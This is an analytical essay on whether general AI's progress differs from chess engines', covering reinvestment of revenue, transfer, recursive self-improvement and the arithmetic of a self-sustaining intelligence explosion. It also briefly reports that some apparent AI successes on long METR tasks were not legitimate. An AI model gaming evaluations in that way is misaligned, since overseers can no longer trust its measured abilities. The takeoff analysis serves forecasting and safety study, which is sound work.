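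The loop is also slow. Cunningham and colleagues expect its larger versions to work more slowly than improvements made inside AI companies. Local opposition can stop data center construction, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

The loop could run through the whole economy, with AI raising output and the extra output paying for more AI, but there is little sign of this yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. So far, the loop runs mainly through the budgets of the companies that make and sell AI.

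### How much of the money comes from investors?

Cunningham and colleagues caution that AI companies fund most of their spending with money from investors, who are betting on future revenue. If so, today's revenue explains less of the growth in compute than the loop suggests.

OpenAI fits this description. It is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion (The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). The *Financial Times* put OpenAI's quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion and Anthropic's at $567 million, as reported by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

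Anthropic fits it less well. Its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, the first time this figure had been positive (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Customers have therefore paid for most of what Anthropic has spent so far.

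Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute in the future at roughly $800 billion, or ten years of revenue at its October pace. OpenAI has committed $750 billion through 2030, or 15 years of revenue at its November pace, and has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Neither company can pay these bills unless its revenue grows several times over or investors make up the difference.

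Investors' money is part of the same driver because it depends on how useful they expect AI to be. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that y could measure the growth in a company's whole budget, including what it raises from investors. But expectations can change faster than models do, so if investors lost confidence, companies might have to cut their spending on compute while their models were still improving.

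### Electricity, computers and chips

Earlier technologies also benefited from reinvestment. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have feedback loops of some kind. Electricity companies sold power for lighting, and later for factory motors and household appliances, and the growing demand helped pay for larger generators that produced power more cheaply. Similarly, businesses, scientists and gamers all helped pay for faster computer chips.

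Chess engines benefited from faster processors but added almost nothing to the demand that paid for them. AI researchers were once in the same position, training neural networks on graphics chips designed for video games. Now data centers provide about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and demand for AI funds the development of the hardware it uses.

Reinvestment therefore distinguishes general AI from chess engines, but not from electricity or computers. Compared with those technologies, general AI's research effort has grown faster. Research effort on chips grew 18-fold in about 42 years, or roughly 7% a year, whereas OpenAI's combined staff and compute grew about 3.2-fold a year between 2022 and 2025.

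Growth this fast can't last for decades the way growth in chips did. You and Bye point out that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is already about a thousandth of the world economy. If that revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in a little over six years. They don't expect this, but the arithmetic implies that either growth will slow within a few years or AI will transform the economy.

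They also see a more ordinary explanation for the growth in 2026. Around the end of 2025, AI agents for programming became good enough that many customers started paying for them, and revenue jumped, much as it had after ChatGPT came out. Once most of those customers have signed up, growth could slow until models become good enough for another large job. On this account, much of the recent revenue came from programming, and general AI's wide usefulness matters mainly because it gives AI more such jobs to expand into.

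### Why transfer could matter

Most chess techniques helped only with chess or similar games. NNUE came from shogi, and alpha–beta pruning works for many two-player games, but neither helps a program write a contract or translate a letter. A better way of training a language model might help with both.

An improvement is worth more when it transfers to many tasks. Suppose that finding a better training method costs $10 million, and that the method is worth $1 million a year in each of 100 kinds of work. A company would need ten years to get its money back if its program did only one kind of work, but about five weeks if its model did all 100.

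The returns to research, r, don't reflect this benefit, because r measures how much more efficient a method becomes, not how many tasks it is good for. Even if general AI and chess had the same r, companies would have far more reason to pay for general AI research.

Transfer would also weaken Grace's argument that general AI should improve gradually because its many skills would reach human level at different times.

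### Do abilities rise together?

Ho, Denain and colleagues tested whether a single number can describe how good a model is at everything. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is nearly the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

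They fitted the formula to 1,324 benchmark scores. The single number accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. One number could not account for so much of the variation if skill at mathematics had little to do with skill at programming or answering science questions.

The general capability score also predicted METR's time horizon better than most individual benchmarks did. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people, and METR chose these tasks separately. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for the typical individual benchmark.

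These results show that abilities rise together, but not that one improvement raises them all. Newer models are trained with more compute, better algorithms and better data, so they would do better on most tests even if each skill had needed its own training. Developers do buy separate practice material for many subjects. To measure transfer, a researcher would have to train a model on one subject and see how much it improved at the others.

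The exceptions suggest that separate training matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho, Denain and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images.

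AI progressed especially fast in mathematics in 2026. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026. Yet Todd found no large effects on employment or economic output by October. Companies take time to adopt new tools, so the lack of large effects doesn't prove that models are much worse at ordinary work, but it does show that a mathematics score is a poor guide to AI's economic value.

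Abilities can differ widely even within a single field. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models in 2026 generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, yet usually failed at complex debugging. They think future models could likewise improve rapidly at tasks that are easy to check and slowly at most others. In that case, better algorithms might bring in little extra revenue, and weak transfer would weaken the economic loop too.

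### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that AI software would be unusual in any of these ways. He was responding on his blog, Overcoming Bias, to Eliezer Yudkowsky soon after Go programs began beating professionals. Yudkowsky saw the programs' sudden progress as support for his prediction of a "foom", in which a small team builds an AI that rapidly becomes far more capable than everyone else's.

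Hanson argued that big innovations are rare in software, as in other products, and that most progress comes from many small ones. One discovery can transform a single product, such as a Go program, but it makes much less difference to a nation, whose economy combines the work of many companies. An AI able to do nearly every kind of mental work would have a scope more like a nation's, so he expected it to need many teams at many companies, sharing a lot of their work, with none very far ahead.

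To convince him otherwise, someone would have to collect data on software projects and innovations and show that some group of AI programs had wider scope and bigger individual gains than other software. A reader replied with a small example from the board game Arimaa. The winning program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many others added very little.

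The part of his objection about scope no longer holds, because one company can now build a single language model that customers use for many kinds of work. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, very few for a company with annualized revenue of around $80 billion. It built on ideas from elsewhere, including the Transformer, but a great many companies didn't have to work together to produce a system with very broad abilities.

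Hanson expected that no team would get very far ahead, and this has held up well so far, even though the leading companies now share much less than he expected. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other on Ho, Denain and colleagues' capability scale. The best scores were rising by 0.55 points a year, so the tenth model was less than five months of progress behind the first.

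The evidence on the size of individual gains is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone provided 72% of the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. However, this figure is a long extrapolation, and the benefits arrived gradually as compute grew. Chess also had a large innovation in NNUE, which strengthened Stockfish about as much as four years of later work did.

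Nobody has yet produced the dataset Hanson asked for. METR's history of 77 NanoGPT records and Gundlach and colleagues' list of improvements are a start, but both cover only language models. Researchers would need similar records for ordinary software, such as databases and operating systems, to find out whether AI innovations are unusually large or general. Even if Hanson is right about the size of AI innovations, transfer could still be an extra driver, because a long series of small improvements is far more useful when each one helps with many tasks.

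## Does AI that does AI research add a further driver?

A general AI model can help with AI research itself. Stockfish can beat any human player, but it can't read its own code, think of a change and submit it to Fishtest. A language model that gets better at programming can write more of the code for its successor, and a good enough one might also decide which experiments to run. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

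AlphaZero's self-play in chess was a more limited version of this loop, because it changed only the numbers inside the network. People designed the network, the search and the training method, and self-play could not improve them.

### Earlier technologies that helped build themselves

Machinists use lathes to cut the parts for more accurate lathes. Engineers use software running on existing computer chips to arrange and simulate the circuits of new ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that if recursive self-improvement just means a technology contributing to its own improvement, the term could apply to almost any technology.

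In the chip industry, this loop was too weak to keep progress going without more people. Designers' computers became vastly faster after the early 1970s, but keeping up Moore's law grew to require about 18 times as much research effort. Computers took over much of the calculating and drawing, but people still had to invent new transistors, develop materials and work out how to manufacture the chips.

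Researchers disagree about whether AI's help with AI research will differ from that of earlier tools. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes some observers as expecting full automation and a rapid acceleration, and others as seeing AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. If the second group is right, a coding agent is much like chip design software, which everyone in the industry uses but which never made progress accelerate rapidly.

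### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress could still slow down, even with AI doing all the research, if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. But progress could also start to accelerate itself while people were still doing part of the work.

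They therefore look for the point at which acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as human staff and compute stop growing. It depends on a loop with three steps:

strength of the loop = r × m × a

A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes models a% more capable, a 1% rise in capability raises research effort by m%, and a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by r%, where r is the returns to research. A 1% gain in efficiency therefore eventually produces a further gain of r × m × a%.

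As with the economic loop, acceleration sustains itself if the strength is above 1. All three numbers can change over time, so an acceleration that starts may later stop.

### Working out the numbers

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They treat each point as an equal proportional step in capability. m is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point, and a is the number of points models gain from a 2.7-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale).

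They set r at about 1 and a at 6.5, the number of ECI points that models have gained from a 2.7-fold rise in training compute. This value of a assumes that better algorithms help as much as the compute they save. The loop's strength exceeds 1 only if m is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each ECI point has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop's strength to exceed 1, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

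To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the programming agent Claude Code. Nobody had then shown conclusively that AI made programmers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in output from using Claude. That works out to about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087), well short of 15%.

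Converting the points back into compute also shows the shortfall. Each 2.7-fold increase in compute adds 6.5 points, so 16 points correspond to a 12-fold increase. Research effort would also have had to grow 12-fold to keep up, but even the researchers' own estimate was only fourfold.

These figures give the loop a strength of 0.56, which would still make it an important driver. An improvement from any outside source would eventually grow to about 2.3 times its original size (1 / (1 − 0.56)). Chess engines gained nothing comparable from their own playing strength.

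### How much the result depends on the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for m. The fourfold figure is an opinion, and they think it is very likely too high. It also describes Claude Mythos Preview, not the model whose score they used. And it covers only people's work, which is just part of research effort. If people supply a third of research effort and compute supplies the rest, making people four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold.

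The value of r is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but some estimates are much higher. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort only tripled, r would be 2.1 and the condition would already be met. The table shows how the strength changes with each assumption.

| Assumptions | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Fourfold gain in research effort, efficiency tripling each year | 0.56 |
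| Twofold gain instead | 0.28 |
| 1.4-fold gain instead | 0.14 |
| Fourfold gain, but only in the third of research effort that people supply | 0.19 |
| Fourfold gain in research effort, efficiency growing sixfold a year | 0.92 |
| Fourfold gain in research effort, efficiency growing tenfold a year | 1.18 |

The figures in the last row probably shouldn't be combined, because the tenfold estimate is more recent than the figures for research effort, which mostly predate coding agents. If AI has been adding to research effort, effort has grown faster than threefold a year, and r is lower than 2.1. Applying the fourfold gain only to people's work would also lower the strength in the last row to about 0.4.

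Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating m from spending instead of opinions. A company can get more AI labor either by running more copies of a model or by using a better model. Older research implies that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, a 1% increase in AI labor raises research effort by AI labor's share of the budget, so

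m = (0.15 to 0.3) × share of the research budget spent on running AI models

To reach 0.15, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI models for research if the upper estimate of 30% is right, and all of it if the lower estimate of 15% is right. Companies don't publish how much they spend on this, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. Both estimates come from 2023 data on other kinds of tasks, so they may not describe today's agents.

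There are good reasons to think m is rising. An average over 16 points hides any change within the period. If AI had made researchers only 1.5 times as productive by the halfway point, each of the last eight points would have raised their productivity by about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since GPT-2 could barely write a working program. They conclude that acceleration probably wasn't self-sustaining in September 2026 but could become so soon.

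### What people report, and what experiments find

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, described in *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, but Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

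Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, up from a few percent before Claude Code, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, academics and researchers, between February and April 2026. It asked how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The two can differ a lot. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the display contributes little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable,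 depending on how METR worded the question.

Even those numbers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge such gains, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

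Respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. That is a rise of about 54% in the first year and 25% in the second. If they are right, m may not be rising as fast as recent experience suggests, but people who can't reliably judge their present productivity are unlikely to predict it well.

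The best reason to doubt self-reports is a 2025 randomized experiment in which METR let experienced open-source programmers use AI on some of their tasks but not others. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) recounts that the programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up. On average, they overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points.

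The models in that experiment are now very old, and METR's attempt to repeat it failed because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour (METR, February 2026). Between 30% and 50% of those in the study also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them unaided. The study therefore missed the programmers and tasks that benefited most from AI, and METR thought its new results probably understated the gain. Bowley adds that people were citing the results as proof of an 18% improvement, although METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable.

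Researchers are therefore unsure whether AI had made technical work 1.2 times or 4 times as productive by early 2026. Under Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions, the loop's strength would be below 1 for any figure in this range.

### What companies do with their compute

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. Compute is scarce, so a company that moves this much of it from experiments to coding agents presumably thinks the agents are worth it.

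The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because the share started low. A share can't exceed 100%, so coding models must have used less than 1% of research compute at the start of the period. OpenAI didn't give the starting or final share. The announcement also describes the inputs to OpenAI's research, not the results. If AI labor has expanded enormously and algorithms have improved only a little faster, the returns to research effort are lower than they seemed.

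### Google DeepMind's two accounts

The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research, though some parts of the work were being automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google credited to more compute and organizational investment.

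Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in a *Financial Times* interview published on November 29. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, writes that AI systems were helping to design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs, but that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process could run on its own.

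Both accounts may be accurate. AI could have helped a great deal with each of those jobs without making the whole process much faster, because some other step limited its speed. A company can also release four versions of a model in five weeks without improving the best one any faster. Some of the gains Kavukcuoglu described may have come after Google finished its October assessment.

Each account also suited its purpose, since a safety report on a new model is more reassuring if AI isn't speeding up research, and an interview about new products is more impressive if it is. The October report is better evidence because it tested the claim against a measure of capability over time. Other companies seem to be in a similar position. Fortune (2026) reported in September that many labs were using one generation of models to help build the next, usually with considerable human oversight.

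### Why faster coding may not mean faster progress

Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the total would still be 50. Cunningham and colleagues think that such uneven abilities will produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the other process too. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

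The same arithmetic applies to research as a whole, where the other process is often an experiment. Experiments made up most of the cost of METR's NanoGPT runs, so if the AI agents had been free, the same money would have paid for only 1.1 to 1.4 times as many experiments. Erdil and colleagues warned in 2024 that growth in compute for experiments might be contributing to software progress without being counted in the usual measures of research effort. If so, some of the progress credited to researchers came from this growth in compute, and adding AI researchers without adding compute would achieve less than past progress suggests.

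Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers will buy a lot more of it, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. They looked at how AI companies responded to such price changes, but they couldn't tell from the data whether useful experiments have to get larger as the leading models do.

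If small experiments remain useful, better algorithms ease the shortage of compute. A method that needs half as much compute lets researchers run twice as many experiments at the same level of performance. This advantage disappears if every experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest training run. Scale-dependent improvements, which help only large models, make it more likely that experiments will have to be that large.

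Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could measure the trade-off between labor and compute by giving its teams random amounts of each, with AI agents in place of some of the people to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Data could also limit the loop. If most algorithmic progress comes from better data, as Millidge argued, an AI that writes excellent code may still have too little to learn from. But AI can help build practice tasks for later models, and Google already uses it to generate training data. This limit should matter least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

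AI research includes many tasks whose answers a computer can check, so the loop of AI improving AI algorithms could become self-sustaining while models hardly improve at most other work.

### Can AI choose what to work on?

Even a company with plenty of compute needs someone to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic considers this judgment, often called research taste, the main advantage people still have over AI.

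Claude is already very good at reaching a goal someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This starting code evidently leaves plenty of room for improvement. The best agent in METR's test gained only about 1.5% on the NanoGPT record, which people had been improving for almost two years.

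In another project, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's results and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

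Anthropic tried to measure judgment more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best Claude model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

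The test includes only moments when the researcher chose badly, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher chose well. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative because all the models were tested on the same moments, though a Claude judge might favor suggestions that resemble its own.

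Studies from outside the company have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another in which AI systems that tried to do research on their own showed weaknesses in choosing ideas and carrying them out.

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even without good judgment about which directions to pursue. Ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, and fix it. If people spend their time choosing directions while Claude does everything else, each of them can direct far more work. The argument is plausible, and Stockfish's history of small improvements supports it. But faster work only helps if people can keep up with it, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude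 writes code faster than people can check it.

### The case for acceleration

Once AI can do all of the research, human judgment and review no longer limit the pace. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered this situation in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then find still better algorithms. If doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the research effort, m × a equals 1, and acceleration is self-sustaining whenever r is above 1. Eth and Davidson thought r was probably above 1.

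In the model of research that gave an r of 0.825 for Stockfish, if research effort rises in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency multiplies efficiency's growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Here λ measures the effect of extra effort, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. With Stockfish's values of 0.392 and 0.476, growth slows by about 6% with each doubling, and ten doublings take 13 times as long as the first. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, which give an r of 1.2, growth speeds up by 7% with each doubling, and ten doublings take 7.5 times as long as the first.

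A self-sustaining acceleration may be quite mild at first. With an r of 1.2, if the first doubling of efficiency took six months, the tenth would still take more than three. Mathematically, efficiency would become infinite after about 15 times the length of the first doubling, which Cunningham and colleagues call an intelligence explosion. In reality, the algorithms would reach some limit before then.

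The argument assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort. If compute for experiments stays the same, and compute supplies two-thirds of research effort, effort rises by only 26%. With an r of 1.2, the strength of the loop would then be 0.4 instead of 1.2. Full automation alone therefore doesn't guarantee a strong loop, and whether abundant AI labor can make up for scarce experiments matters more than the value of r.

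In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (April 2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues made a broader case, considering several technologies that improve one another, as AI software and computer chips might. A technology that is 1% better needs 1% more discovery to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises its own rate of discovery by 0.6% and the other's by 0.5%. If only one improves, its growth slows, but if both improve by 1%, discovery in each rises by 1.1% and growth speeds up in both.

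Cunningham and colleagues use this result to add the strength of the research loop to that of the loop in which better models bring in money for more compute. The rough estimate for the money loop was 0.65 to 0.83, without counting the staff that revenue pays for. The research loop adds 0.56 if Anthropic's fourfold figure applies to all research effort, or 0.19 if it applies only to people's work. The total is between 0.84 and 1.39, so AI's help with research might be enough to make the combined loop self-sustaining even though neither loop is strong enough alone. These estimates are far too uncertain to establish that this has happened, and the money loop would still be slow. For example, developers have canceled $85 billion worth of US data center projects over the past three years because of local opposition.

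Forecasters have taken this possibility seriously. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with those in the study, because a model could build its successor without working any faster than people do now.

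## Has AI progressed in a different pattern from chess engines?

If AI were already speeding up its own development, its capabilities should be rising faster than they used to. Chess engines provide a comparison because they improved without speeding up their own development. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by an average of 54 points a year between 1984 and 2020, and a straight line fits the record well.

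AI Impacts measured sudden jumps in chess engine ratings by how many years of ordinary progress each equaled. The largest, in 2008, equaled four years. The data end in 2018, before NNUE made Stockfish 12 between 105 and 168 points stronger than Stockfish 11. At 54 points a year, that gain equaled two to three years of progress.

Chess engines didn't improve faster as time went on, either. From 2008 to 2016, when the top program on the Swedish list ran on the same hardware each year, the top rating rose by only 128 points, or 16 a year. In matches between versions of Stockfish, its developers measured gains of just under 50 points a year before NNUE and about 42 a year more recently.

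### Most algorithms improve rarely or not at all

Chess engines may have improved smoothly because of the kind of problem chess is. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. It counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if, in the worst case, the number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

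About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Most of that 14% began with an algorithm whose running time grew exponentially and later got one that scaled far better. For example, programmers sometimes need to arrange items in a search tree so that the most common ones are quickest to find. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one that takes about n³ steps for n items, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one that takes about n log n. For 1,000 items, Hu and Tucker's method takes roughly 10,000 steps, compared with a billion for Knuth's.

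Problem size matters here too. With 1,000 items, 18% of the families had improved faster than computer hardware, but with a billion, 43% had. The median family improved by 6% a year at the smaller size and 28% at the larger.

Sherry and Thompson found that hardware improved smoothly while algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps. Their method makes algorithmic progress look more uneven than it is in practice, because it leaves out any change that speeds up a program by a constant factor. They also covered only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and left out chess ratings because nobody can verify that an engine's move is the best one.

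Like chess engines, language models rely on good approximations rather than guaranteed exact answers, and people can improve these approximations in thousands of small steps. So this study gives little reason to think that chess is a poor guide to language models, even though it is a poor guide to algorithms in general.

### Trends in general AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the fairest measure to compare with chess ratings because its formula closely resembles Elo's. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

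The newer trend has been about as steady as the one in chess. The best score rose by about 15 points a year from September 2024 to August 2025, and at the same rate from then until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

The largest jump since GPT-4 came with those first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That equals 13 months of progress at 6 points a year, or a little over two years at the rate of about 3 points a year seen from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either way, the jump was smaller than the 2008 jump in chess. GPT-4 may have been a bigger jump, since it scored 13 points more than a version of GPT-3.5 from the same year, but the index includes too few earlier models to show how fast scores were normally rising then.

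General AI has therefore not been jumpier than chess on this measure, but its rate of progress more than doubled, which never happened in the chess record.

METR's time horizon shows a similar change. It is usually given as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. METR's more recent estimate for models since 2023 is 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is about sevenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives tenfold a year for recent models, up from 3.3-fold in METR's original estimate.

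The doubling time doesn't depend much on the details of the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

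However, the same proportional increase in task length may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models from 2023 and much of 2024 had horizons in the easier range, so their horizons probably grew faster than their abilities did. Later models' horizons grew even faster on the longer, harder tasks, which makes the acceleration look more real.

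The time horizon can no longer measure the best models well. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, but in October METR still had no estimate for several newer models. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results increasingly depended on the choice of analysis as models solved most of its tasks. Correcting one mistake had shortened recent horizons by up to 20%. Reviewers also found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours weren't legitimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Chess never had this problem to the same degree, because researchers can always test a strong engine against another strong engine.

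### How quickly AI crossed the human range in mathematics

Results in mathematics show more clearly than an index score or a task length which people an AI system can match. In October 2021 OpenAI gave school word problems to a system based on GPT-3 and to a small group of children aged nine to twelve. The children got 60% right and the system got 55%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. By September 2026 an AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the world's best mathematicians had failed to solve.

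In mathematics, AI went from worse than an ordinary child to better than the best experts, on at least some problems, in about five years, compared with four decades for chess engines. Grace noted in 2015 that there were few clear cases of AI progressing this far in years instead of decades. The most obvious ones Grace cited were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic, whereas research mathematics is neither easy nor narrow.

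The comparison is imperfect because a chess champion has to play well in every kind of position, whereas OpenAI's model had results for fewer than a tenth of the open problems it had tried by October 2026. Programmers who began working on chess in the 1950s also had to wait for hardware to improve, but AI developers already had enormous data centers by 2021. AlphaZero could go from random moves to Stockfish's level in about four hours because DeepMind trained it on 2017 hardware. The time a program takes to cross the range of human ability therefore depends partly on how much computing power is available when people start trying.

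The four decades in chess are therefore a poor forecast for any skill that developers begin working on now. But some skills may not follow the pattern of mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have spent heavily on training.

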